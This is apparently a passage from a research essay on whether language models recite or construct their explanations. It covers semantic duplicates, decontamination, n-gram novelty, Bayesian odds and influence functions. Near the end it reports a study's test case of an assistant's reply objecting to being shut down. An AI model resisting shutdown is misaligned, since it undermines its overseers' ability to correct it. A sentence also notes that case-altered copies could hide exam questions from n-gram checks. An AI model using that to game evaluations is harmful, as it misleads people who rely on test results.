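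These figures depend on a broad definition. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test one. For example, one MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. They match it with a training problem, which is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The two problems look unrelated, but the same algorithm solves both if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1.

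Such matches make up much of the total. Among the 2,350 pairs that the study sorted by type, 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs had different problem statements but the same underlying algorithm. Paraphrases in the same language made up only 9.9% and 19.3%, respectively. In terms of the ice example, many of the duplicates are closer to C, which applies A's argument to silicon, than to B. The study doesn't show that three-quarters of the CodeForces problems have a paraphrase in Olmo 3's training data.

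The judge also made errors. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand and compared their labels with the judge's. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task, but it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces duplicates and 16.5% of the MBPP ones when the test problem was only a special case of the training problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs in any category of non-duplicates. The researchers conclude that their figures are underestimates.

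That conclusion is safer for the number of duplicate pairs than for the share of problems with at least one. The judge accepted 4.5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs, so if it compared each problem with 100 unrelated passages, it would accept four or five on average, and almost every problem would have at least one false duplicate. False duplicates can't explain the whole MBPP result, because about 40% of a random sample of high-similarity matches were duplicates and the second model rechecked what the first had flagged. On CodeForces, the judge accepted none of the unrelated pairs in the hand-labelled sample, but there were only 23.

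Decontamination, the removal of test items and their copies from training data, would have caught very few of these pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published methods on them. The most effective was OpenAI's GPT-4 check for 50 shared characters, which removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Olmo 3's own procedure removed 5.8% and 0.1%. MinHash with a cut-off of 0.8, plus a check for shared 13-grams, removed 0.09% of the CodeForces pairs and none of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The test was somewhat unfair to these methods, because the pairs were what remained after Ai2 had already decontaminated the data. But methods that look for shared wording can't be expected to match two problems that have only an algorithm in common.

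### What a model gains from semantic duplicates

Finding a duplicate in the training data doesn't show that it affected the model. To test for an effect, Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned Olmo 3, training the finished model further on a small set of examples. They split each benchmark in half, trained on duplicates of one half (the seen problems) with worked solutions, and tested on the original problems from both halves. They made the semantic duplicates themselves, for instance by having a model write a new murder mystery around the same clues and culprit.

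The first control was a related benchmark, on which the model's score should also rise if it had become better at reasoning in general. The second was training on corpus passages that were close to the test problems in embedding space but weren't duplicates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark and related control | Finetuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
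| MuSR; True Detective | Nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates (new story, same logic) | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| | Similar non-duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic; ARC-Challenge | Nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates (paraphrased) | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Semantic duplicates (paraphrased, reordered, new categories) | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
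| | Similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP; HumanEval | Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates (new Python solutions) | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, finetuning on semantic duplicates raised scores by about 20 points, as much as finetuning on exact duplicates did. Scores rose equally on mysteries that had no duplicate in the finetuning data, so the model can't have recited those answers. It seems to have learned how this kind of mystery works, but the gain didn't carry over to True Detective, a different set of detective stories. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. The evidence that the gain didn't carry over is weak, however, because Olmo 3 scored only slightly better than guessing on True Detective, which may have been too hard to show an improvement.

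ZebraLogic was an exception. Paraphrased puzzles made almost no difference, and puzzles with every change applied at once lowered the score by more than eight points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the rewritten puzzles and their solutions had drifted too far from the originals. The benchmark was also a poor choice for a clean test. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data already contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of its puzzles, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to the model. Ai2 has since fixed the error.

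HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, was the control for MBPP, so the model's score on it should have stayed flat. Instead, it rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, whereas training on exact duplicates lowered it to 49.2%. The semantic duplicates were new working programs with a comment above each line, so they may have taught the model something about programming in general, in which case the gain wasn't shallow.

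Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic number of duplicates. From the MBPP results, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given test problem. They finetuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the run with 500 of them replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen mysteries than those trained without them. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. Although the number of duplicates per mystery was realistic, the total for the benchmark was not, since one training example in twenty was a MuSR duplicate.

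None of the four benchmarks requires an explanation. Equivalence is easier to check for code, because a computer can run two programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. There is no such test for two explanations of why ice floats, so a study of explanations would have to rely more heavily on the judge.

### Translations and machine rewriting

A translation keeps a text's meaning but almost never matches its n-grams. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, deliberately trained models on translated benchmarks. The models' scores on the originals rose, and methods based on shared text didn't detect the contamination. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) also reports that four models scored higher on the English MMLU after training on Arabic versions of it.

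Yao and colleagues tested for such training without searching the data by replacing the wrong options in each multiple-choice question with correct answers to other questions. This should make the test easier for someone who knows the subject, because the wrong options are now irrelevant to the question, but harder for a model that only remembers which answers were correct, because it has seen every option as a correct answer.

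The more capable a model is, the more a translation affects it like a second copy of the original. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, calculated the direction in which training on each of 1,000 web texts would push a model's weights, and did the same for Chinese, French and German translations. In weak models, the direction for a translation was often no closer to the original's than the direction for an unrelated English text was. In stronger models, the directions for the original and its translation were increasingly similar. A capable model may therefore have learned much the same thing from a German page about ice as it would have from an English one, but a search in English would not find the German page.

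Good web text is scarce, so developers also have models rewrite it, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common methods. One rewrites web pages in clear prose like Wikipedia's. The other turns them into questions and answers, so a page on the density of ice could become a question about why ice floats, followed by an explanation. The training data then contains explanations written as answers to the kind of questions users ask, even if no person ever wrote them that way.

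Training data can include very large amounts of rephrased text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the company that prepared the data for the Trinity models generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion of them with methods based on rephrasing web pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) produced FinePhrase, a rephrased dataset of 486 billion tokens. *BeyondWeb* (2025) lists xAI and the developers of Kimi among those investing heavily in rephrased data. Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed training sets to contain more semantic duplicates than they found, partly because Olmo 3's main pre-training mix has relatively few rephrasings.

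Rewriting also makes a corpus more repetitive than its size suggests. Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million web documents, which they had expected to be free of exact and near-duplicates, and measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbour. In samples of more than about 10 million documents, the neighbours were much closer than expected from the trend in smaller samples. In a corpus made entirely of rewritten web pages, this happened at about a tenth of that size. Tracing an explanation in such a corpus requires searching the rewritten pages as well as the originals, and each original may have several rewrites.

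### Where to draw the line

All of these methods need a rule for when two texts count as the same, and researchers have not agreed on one. Even for shared wording, the cut-off makes a large difference. *Zyda* (2024), an open training corpus, began as 2 trillion tokens. Removing documents with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more left 1.5 trillion, and lowering the cut-off to 0.4 left 1.3 trillion, so the choice between these cut-offs determined whether 200 billion tokens counted as duplicates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* sets the cut-off between training samples at 0.95, while Broder grouped 30 million web pages at 0.5. The length of the n-grams also matters. A and A′ have a similarity of 0.56 with 3-grams and 0.50 with 5-grams, but 0 with the 13-grams used for Zyda, because their longest shared run is eleven words.

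Embedding similarity also needs different cut-offs for different subjects. Yang and colleagues found that a cosine cut-off of 0.8 could work for abstract algebra questions but would miss rephrased sociology questions, while a cut-off of 0.4 would produce many false positives in algebra. A cut-off chosen on physics explanations might well fail on explanations in law.

Similarity also isn't transitive. Broder points out that consecutive drafts of a paper may be roughly the same although the first and the hundredth are very different. An explanation that people have copied and edited for years can change in the same way, and there may be no clear point at which it became a new one.

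A language-model judge doesn't need a numerical cut-off, but it does need instructions on what counts as a match. Yang and colleagues found pairs of age problems in GSM-8K that differed only in the names and numbers, and left open whether these should count as duplicates. Yoneda and colleagues count such pairs as leaks. Spiesberger and colleagues gave their judge different instructions for each benchmark. For MBPP, it had to decide whether two texts described the same programming task. For CodeForces, it could also accept a training problem that supplied the key insight for the test problem.

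Those two instructions would lead to different judgments about ice and silicon. A doesn't explain why solid silicon floats, so C is not a duplicate of A under the same-task standard. But A contains the insight that a solid can float because its atoms or molecules lock into an open structure, which could be enough to make C a duplicate under the CodeForces standard.

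## Why new wording does not show that an explanation was constructed

Suppose a user asks a model why ice floats, searches the whole of its training data for the answer, and finds no sentence like it. It is tempting to conclude that the model worked the explanation out. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. No long run of the explanation's words occurs in the training data.
2. If the model had recited the explanation, such a run would occur there.
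3. An explanation that a model did not recite is one that it constructed.
4. Therefore, the model constructed this explanation.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But the first premise holds for most of what people and models write, and there is good evidence against the other two.

### Most long runs of words are new anyway

Long runs of words rarely repeat, because a writer can continue almost any sentence in several ways. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) had GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and three smaller models continue texts from outside their training data. Most five-word runs in the continuations were new, meaning absent from the training data, and so were nearly all runs of more than six words. The human originals had more new runs of fewer than six words than the models' text did, but fewer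 new runs of more than six. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) counts only runs of four, five and six words, because nearly all shorter runs occur in the training data and nearly all longer ones don't.

A model's output can be mostly new on average and still include long copied passages. GPT-2 sometimes reproduced training passages of more than 1,000 words. McCoy and colleagues suspect that models do this mainly with text that occurs many times. For example, the three smaller models all produced the same 100-word passage from Wikipedia's articles on the Boat Race, an annual rowing contest. That passage occurs 56 times in their training data. A model whose output is otherwise almost entirely new might copy a popular explanation in the same way.

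Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, repeated the count with Pythia, a family of models trained on the 334 billion tokens of the Pile. In text from the largest Pythia model, 93% of the 10-token runs were new, compared with 98% in Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile was complete. The model's text was slightly less original than people's, but one should expect a 10-token run from either to be missing from the training data.

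The results of such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of human text. Merrill and colleagues also compared Pythia's output with a part of the Pile that its developers had kept out of training, and the model's text looked more original than the human text. But a quarter of those human documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, and 2.4% occurred there in full, because the Pile contains many duplicates. McCoy and colleagues also took their human texts from the same collections as the training data, which may partly explain why long runs of tokens were more often new in their models' text than in the human text.

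The novelty of a model's wording also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less probable token. When Merrill and colleagues lowered it from the standard value of 1 to 0.5, the share of new 10-token runs fell from 93% to 71%. Raising the temperature makes wording more original only by adding randomness, which has nothing to do with how the model arrived at an explanation.

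It is also unclear how long a "long run" has to be. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) had three models, one of them a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, continue ordinary sentences, then searched the models' pre-training data for matching text. The longest matching run in each continuation averaged 13 to 18 tokens. Nearly all 10-token runs could still be new, since a 256-token passage contains 247 of them and a 15-token match accounts for only six. The first premise would be false of many ordinary passages with a cut-off of 10 tokens and true of most with a cut-off of 50, so neither cut-off separates recited explanations from constructed ones.

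New wording isn't a sign of quality either. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in short passages of fiction by people and models. An expression counted as creative if a writer found it original and it made sense both by itself and in context. Among the quarter of expressions with the most unusual word sequences, about 91% of the judgments were that the expression wasn't creative. Most expressions of any kind failed this test, however, since the writers found only about 7% of them original. More usefully, the study found that the more unusual the two OLMo models' wording was, the less often it made sense in context. Human writing showed no such pattern. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5 wrote of "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". That phrase is probably missing from any corpus because it makes little sense, and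 an explanation can be new for the same reason.

The argument's first premise has to be true, but it doesn't have to be surprising. The argument therefore depends on whether recitation would have produced a run of words that matches the training data.

### Old content in new words

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for uncredited borrowing in 50 research documents written by AI systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote 36 of these using a published procedure for generating research ideas. They were new research proposals on topics the experts knew. The other 14 were examples that researchers on two earlier projects had chosen to showcase their systems. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method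 combined two or three earlier ones.

Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the scores according to their replies. Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) kept a score of 4 or 5. Another six had such a score, but their source authors could not be reached. Including those six would bring the total to 36%. One of the showcase proposals followed an existing paper's method throughout but renamed its parts. For example, it called a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly items are connected, a "resonance graph". Experts in the earlier project had reviewed proposals like this for novelty without noticing the source.

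Automatic checkers did badly. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, found the source of none of the twelve documents, and OpenScholar, a search system for scientific papers, found one. For a larger test, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 papers as disguised proposals. They then asked two models to detect the copying under three conditions:

| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
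|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal and its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Turnitin and OpenScholar identified none of the 36 proposals they were tested on as copies. The models usually recognised a disguised copy when given the original, so finding the original was the harder part. But every proposal in this test was a copy, so the 89% doesn't show how often the models would have mistaken an original proposal for a copy.

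The expert study has more serious weaknesses. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism, and the source authors lowered four of the scores by two points or more. The experts also didn't examine any human proposals in the same way, so we don't know how many of those would have failed. Most importantly, the procedure that generated the 36 proposals retrieved related papers while composing them, so the borrowed methods may have come from those papers and not from the training data. The study shows that a plagiarism detector can miss close borrowing when the wording is new, but it doesn't show that a model recited its training data.

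Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, linked new wording to training data more directly. They took functions, which are short units of a program, from the data for a late stage of training of Olmo 3 and two other models. They gave each model the opening of a function and had it write the rest. An AI agent then ran the original and the model's version on ten inputs and compared what they did. Meeus and colleagues counted a function as memorised in new wording if it met three conditions:

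- The two versions behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Their wording differed by more than a set amount.
- A version of the model from before that stage of training could not reproduce the behaviour.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three, depending on the model and the programming language. In one case, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reproduced the original's hard-coded rules in a completely restructured program, while the earlier version of the model generated different rules. Comparing the text alone missed over 90% of the functions that running the code identified.

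Gupta and Pruthi's study lacks the third condition, but that condition isn't a perfect control, because the later version of a model may be a better programmer. Meeus and colleagues reduced this problem by selecting functions with distinctive logic, such as a company's own business rules, which are hard to guess through skill. But their limit on shared wording was generous, so some of the "new" versions may still contain long runs from the original. The results therefore count most strongly against the second premise in cases like the restructured Olmo 3 program, where little of the wording survived.

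A model can produce a text word for word when its training data contain no long stretch of that text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, whose deletion experiments were described earlier, took texts of about 250 tokens that were too recent for the models to have seen. They made up to 2,000 copies of each text, replaced random tokens in each copy, and finetuned small models on the results. With about half the tokens replaced, a model with 0.5 billion parameters could still complete the original exactly. The model could have learned the text only from the damaged copies, yet searching them for a long stretch of the original would find almost nothing. Few corpora contain deliberately damaged texts, but many contain copies of the same passage with different errors and omissions.

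Measures against copying can also produce paraphrases. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes an adjustment to a Pythia model that made exact copying less common. At a weak setting, the share of outputs that were close in meaning to the training text but not exact copies rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Some increase was likely, because an output that stops being an exact copy can move into this group.

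The second premise can be repaired by making it about content instead of wording. If the model had recited the explanation, the training data would contain a passage with the same content. This is true almost by definition, but showing that no such passage exists requires a search by meaning, with its problems of cut-offs and unreliable judges. Base rates also matter. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) measured how close in meaning the output of SmolLM, a family of small open models, was to the nearest passages in its pre-training data. They divided this by the same measure for human text from outside that data. When the original SmolLM models continued a human text, the ratio was about 1, so their output was about as close to the training data as human text is.

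### Explaining it in one's own words

Another reply is that a paraphrase is itself a sign of understanding. Teachers rely on this when they ask students to explain something in their own words. The philosopher Alison Hills, writing about moral understanding in 2009, listed explaining in one's own words among six abilities that someone who understands why a claim is true should have. The others are following another person's explanation, drawing the conclusion from the reasons, supplying the reasons for the conclusion, and doing each of the last two in a similar case.

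Writing teachers know that students can seem to use their own words when they haven't. In the 1990s, Rebecca Moore Howard introduced the term "patchwriting" for copying a source and then deleting some words, altering the grammar or substituting synonyms. Sentence A, for example, could be patchwritten as "Ice floats because its molecules freeze into an airy lattice that takes up extra room." Howard argued that students often write this way because they are still struggling to understand a difficult text, and that teachers shouldn't treat it simply as cheating.

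The test works fairly well on people because those who don't understand a passage tend to rewrite it badly, either staying close to the original, as in patchwriting, or accidentally changing its meaning. A student who doesn't know the scientific sense of "lattice" might rewrite "open lattice" as "open fence".

Models rarely give themselves away like this, because rewriting is one of the things they do best. Developers use them to rephrase trillions of tokens of web text, and GPT-4o disguised 480 research papers on request. Rewriting a sentence also takes less knowledge of its subject than one might think:

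"Blickets float because their dorps set into an open mesh that takes up more room."

"When dorps set, they form a loose mesh and need more space, which is why blickets stay on the surface."

Anyone who reads English can write the second sentence from the first without knowing what a blicket is. The writer has to preserve what causes what, but that only requires knowing how English expresses causes. The writer could reword a false explanation just as well.

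The abilities on Hills's list that involve a similar case are harder to fake. Someone who understands why ice floats should be able to say what would have to be true of silicon for it to float too, and why solid wax sinks. Rewording A does not help explain why the wax sinks. Feynman's question about the light on the bay was a similar test, because the students couldn't answer it by rephrasing Brewster's law.

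### A lookup table with a paraphraser

A thought experiment shows that a machine can give replies in new wording without constructing any of them. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Its programmers have already worked out a sensible reply to everything a person could say in a conversation of limited length, given all that came before. The machine would seem as intelligent as a person, but Block argued that it has no intelligence of its own, since the programmers did all the thinking.

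The machine could also have a paraphraser that rewords text using grammar and synonyms. When someone asks why ice floats, the machine finds A in its table and passes it to the paraphraser without the question. The paraphraser turns A into B, or into a different version each time. Searching the table for the words of B would find nothing. Every explanation from this machine could therefore have new wording even though the machine constructed none of them.

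Language models are not built like Block's table, which would need more entries than there are particles in the universe. Even a model's training data are too large for it to store. At two bytes per weight, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 takes up 64 gigabytes, while its 4.6 trillion tokens of training text would take up about 9,200 gigabytes at two bytes each. The model can't have stored most of that text, so it must have learned patterns that apply to many texts.

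Limited space in the weights is a good reason to doubt that models recite every explanation, but it gives little reason to doubt that they recite a familiar one. A million explanations of 100 tokens each would take up 0.2 gigabytes, or about 0.3% of the size of the weights. This comparison is rough because models don't store text the way a disk does, but lack of space is unlikely to stop a model from memorising an explanation of why ice floats.

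A very good paraphraser might have to be intelligent, but its intelligence would lie in rewriting. If the table contained the false claim that ice floats because it traps air bubbles, the paraphraser would reword that claim as well as a true one.

### Neither recited nor constructed

An assistant that finds an explanation on the web while answering and rewords it has neither recited the explanation from training data nor constructed it for the case at hand. This is an exception to the third premise, which assumes that every explanation is one or the other.

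Filling in a template is a harder case. Many school problems in training data differ only in their numbers, and a model can learn the solution steps and apply them to a new problem, producing an explanation that may appear nowhere in the training data. The model still has to recognise that the template applies and put each number in the right place, but it takes the reasoning from the examples it learned from. Recognising that the template applies is most of the difficulty with ice and silicon, but almost none of it with two nearly identical word problems. The murder-mystery results for Olmo 3 may involve something similar, since finetuning helped just as much on mysteries that had no duplicate in the finetuning data.

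McCoy and colleagues found the same ambiguity in single words. GPT-2 could have produced "elephants" by a rule, adding "s" to "elephant", or by analogy, replacing "giraffe" with "elephant" in "giraffes". Both processes produce the same word, so the word alone doesn't show which one the model used. Sometimes the output is better evidence of the process. After a prompt containing "torero", a bullfighter, GPT-2 produced "tearro", "tornro" and "tearingros". All three words were new, but English has no rule for adding "ro" to a verb. The model had apparently treated the "tore" in "torero" as a form of "tear" and substituted other forms.

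A model may also join pieces from several sources, as in five of Gupta and Pruthi's twelve confirmed cases. An explanation could similarly combine the open lattice from one page with the link between density and floating from another. Whether recombining remembered fragments counts as construction is unsettled.

Finally, some new explanations are just mistakes. In an example from Davydov and colleagues, two versions of SmolLM2 answered a question about swallowing gum. The base model said that it isn't harmful, which was very close to text in the training data. The instruction-tuned version said that gum can block the digestive system and is best avoided, which was much further from anything in the data. The benchmark's answer is that gum passes through the body. Davydov and colleagues count both replies as correct, but the instruction-tuned version's reply is more misleading, even though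 it is more original.

Defining "constructed" as "not recited" would save the third premise, but the argument would then show only that the explanation was not recited. It would no longer show that the model worked anything out, the claim that made the conclusion interesting.

### How far new wording shifts the odds

New wording is still evidence that a model constructed its explanation, though not proof. A model that recites will sometimes recite word for word, so finding no match rules out some of the ways it could have recited. The following calculation uses Bayes' rule and invented numbers to illustrate the size of the effect.

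Suppose that an explanation was either recited or constructed, and that the two are equally likely before anyone searches. Suppose also that a search finds no long run for 95% of constructed explanations and 60% of recited ones, because models often recite in other words. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the model constructed the explanation is

P(constructed | no match) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.61

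The search has raised the probability from 50% to 61%. The same assumptions give these results for other starting points:

| Probability of construction before the search | After finding no match | After finding a match |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 1% |
| 50% | 61% | 11% |
| 80% | 86% | 33% |

The first row is probably the most realistic for a question as common as why ice floats, and there an explanation in new words is still most likely recited. With these numbers, finding a match also changes the probability much more than finding none.

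The result depends heavily on the assumption that 60% of recited explanations escape the search. If a model nearly always recited word for word, so that only 5% escaped, finding no match would raise the probability that the explanation was constructed from 50% to 95%, which would make it good evidence in practice. But if recited explanations were like Gupta and Pruthi's twelve borrowed documents, none of which Turnitin traced to its source, close to 100% would escape, and finding no match would barely raise the probability above 50%.

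A search by meaning could provide much stronger evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it finds no match for 80% of constructed explanations and 10% of recited ones. Finding no match would then raise the probability of construction from 50% to 89%. But such a search will nearly always find a match for a familiar explanation, whether or not the model recited it.

### Shared wording does not prove recitation

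As the competition problem about the lottery showed, a match doesn't prove that an explanation was recited either. A match looks like strong evidence in the table above only because we assumed that 5% of constructed explanations contain one. If 30% did, a match would lower the probability of construction only from 50% to 43%.

That percentage varies with the subject. Davydov and colleagues found that correct answers to school mathematics problems were closer to the training data than correct answers to general questions or rewriting tasks, and they attribute this to the limited number of ways to write out a solution. Even ordinary prose can contain a long match. Merrill and colleagues found that the human texts written after the Pile was complete included one run of 66 tokens that also occurs in the Pile.

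Common words can also express an original thought. In a study by Saakyan and colleagues, 8% of the expressions that writers judged creative were in the quarter with the least unusual word sequences. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a human-written story about a failing relationship. The writer who chose it admired what it revealed about the narrator, which counting matching words cannot measure.

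The clearest evidence comes from Meeus and colleagues, who used earlier versions of models as controls. After training on a set of Python functions, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reproduced 1.6% of them almost word for word, but the version from before that training already reproduced 1.2%. Its earlier training data may have included nearly identical code, or the functions may have been so conventional that any good programmer would have written them that way. Either way, most of the matches don't show that the model learned the code from this set.

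## Whether a matching text was the source of the explanation

Suppose a search of the training data finds a web page containing sentence A, and the model has just written A′. The model may have learned the explanation from that page. It may also have learned it from other pages or worked it out, in which case it would have written much the same sentence without that page. The search can't distinguish these cases, because it shows only that the page was there to learn from. Liu, Blanton and colleagues treat the shared wording that OLMoTrace finds as only a rule of thumb for influence, so they warn against reading matches as causes.

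Finding out whether the page mattered would require a counterfactual test. One would compare the model with another trained without the page or any duplicate of it, and check whether the second model still gives this explanation.

### Training with and without a text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this test into a formula. The counterfactual memorization of a text x is

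mem(x) = average M(x) of models trained with x − average M(x) of models trained without x

M(x) measures how well a model does on x. Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly when it has the preceding text. Here is the calculation for sentence A with invented numbers, three models in each group, and each of the fifteen words counted as a token:

| | Correct words, trained with the page | Correct words, trained without it | mem(A) |
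|---|---|---|---|
| No other page contains A | 12, 13, 11 (average 0.80) | 6, 5, 7 (average 0.40) | 0.40 |
| One other page contains A | 13, 14, 12 (average 0.87) | 12, 13, 11 (average 0.80) | 0.07 |

In the second row, the models perform better on A than before, yet the score for the page is close to zero because models trained without the page learn A almost as well from the other copy. The test therefore has to leave out the duplicates too.

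The effect of a single document is too small to see against the chance differences between two training runs, so it has to be averaged over many runs. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models (112 million parameters) for each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document. The highest scores went to unusual texts, such as an old news report printed entirely in capitals (0.65). Formulaic articles about stock options, which exist in many near-identical versions, scored about 0.04.

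The same models can also show how much one text affects another if M is measured on the second text, which could be an explanation that a model wrote. Zhang and colleagues found the strongest effects between almost identical articles. They also measured effects on 24,576 articles generated by Grover, a news-writing model, and found fewer strong ones than on articles written by people. But their models were much smaller than Grover and had trained on only part of its data, so a weak effect on them doesn't rule out a strong one on Grover.

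Retraining the original model instead of small substitutes is rarely practical. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so one pass of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 through its 4.6 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²³ operations. A processor that performs 400 trillion operations a second would need about 600,000 hours for one such run and about 245 million hours for 400. Even on a modest scale, retraining takes substantial computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studied how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 processor-hours just to check its results by retraining.

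Some versions of the test take less compute. In the study of Python functions described earlier, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues compared a model with a version saved before the training stage that contained the functions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) fits many experiments into one training run. One of these experiments removed 1,000 passages that the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had memorised. Many of the passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which are a poor guide to explanations.

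### Deciding what to leave out

Leaving out "every duplicate" requires a rule for what counts as one, and the choice of rule matters a lot, as deletion experiments by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues show. Their models, retrained without exact copies of certain passages, could still complete some of them, including definitions, which are closer to explanations than most of the evidence in this field. Given a page heading and the start of a standard definition of dyslexia, a retrained model finished the definition word for word. Other pages probably quote the same definition under different headings, and because the deleted passage included its heading, removing exact copies would have left those pages in the training data.

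Many developers and researchers define membership by n-grams. In the version that Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested, a text is a member if it shares at least one n-gram with any training document. With n set to 50, the dyslexia passage was not a member, but the model could still recite it.

A smaller n creates a different problem, because short n-grams can match unrelated text. Deleting exact copies removed about 0.05% of the training tokens, deleting everything that shared a 10-gram with one of the passages removed under 2%, and doing the same with 5-grams removed 31%. Few of the passages survived the 5-gram deletion, but most of the deleted text was presumably unrelated to any particular passage. Sentence A would become a member as soon as any page contained "that takes up more room". With a long n-gram, however, A would be a non-member even if the training data contained the version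 with scattered edits.

In a variant of their experiment with damaged copies of a text, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues randomly changed the case of letters. Most models tokenize "float" and "fLoAt" differently, so the copies shared almost no long n-grams with the original. Models finetuned on these copies could often complete the original text, and larger models generally did better. A developer could hide exam questions in training data this way and still report that an n-gram check had found no overlap.

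Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest treating a group of similar texts as the unit of membership. This suits explanations better, because a model trained on ten pages about ice mostly learns what the pages have in common. It also again raises the question of how similar two texts must be to belong to the same group.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions try to predict the result of the test from the finished model alone. They rely on the loss, L, which is low when a model finds a text probable. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, has one number for each weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. If the same small changes to the weights would make both a document d and an explanation e more probable, then training on d probably helped the model to produce e. The estimate is

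influence of d on e ≈ ∇L(e)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average loss on the training data curves as the weights change. Its inverse lowers a document's score when the document mostly affects weights that the rest of the training data tightly constrains.

In a model with only two weights, an explanation might have the gradient (2, 1) and two documents the gradients (3, 0) and (0, 4). Without H, multiplying the matching entries and adding them gives the first document a score of 2 × 3 = 6 and the second 1 × 4 = 4. If changing the second weight raises the training loss four times as much as changing the first by the same amount, H⁻¹ divides the second document's score by four. The scores are then 6 and 1, so the first document looks far more important.

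For a model with 32 billion parameters, H would have about 10²¹ entries, so researchers approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) did this for models of up to 52 billion parameters by treating the layers as independent and ignoring some of the parameters. One test case was an assistant's reply objecting to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with it. In the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal talks with a crew about to leave it behind, and it shared hardly any wording with the reply. If the estimate is right, a search for matching words would have missed the most influential passage and might have returned irrelevant ones.

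The influence function formula assumes that there is one best setting of the weights and that training has reached it. Language models don't meet these assumptions, because neural networks have many good settings and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them exactly. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared the formula's estimates with actual retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, but poorly for neural networks, partly because a network retrained from scratch can end up with different weights for reasons unrelated to the missing document.

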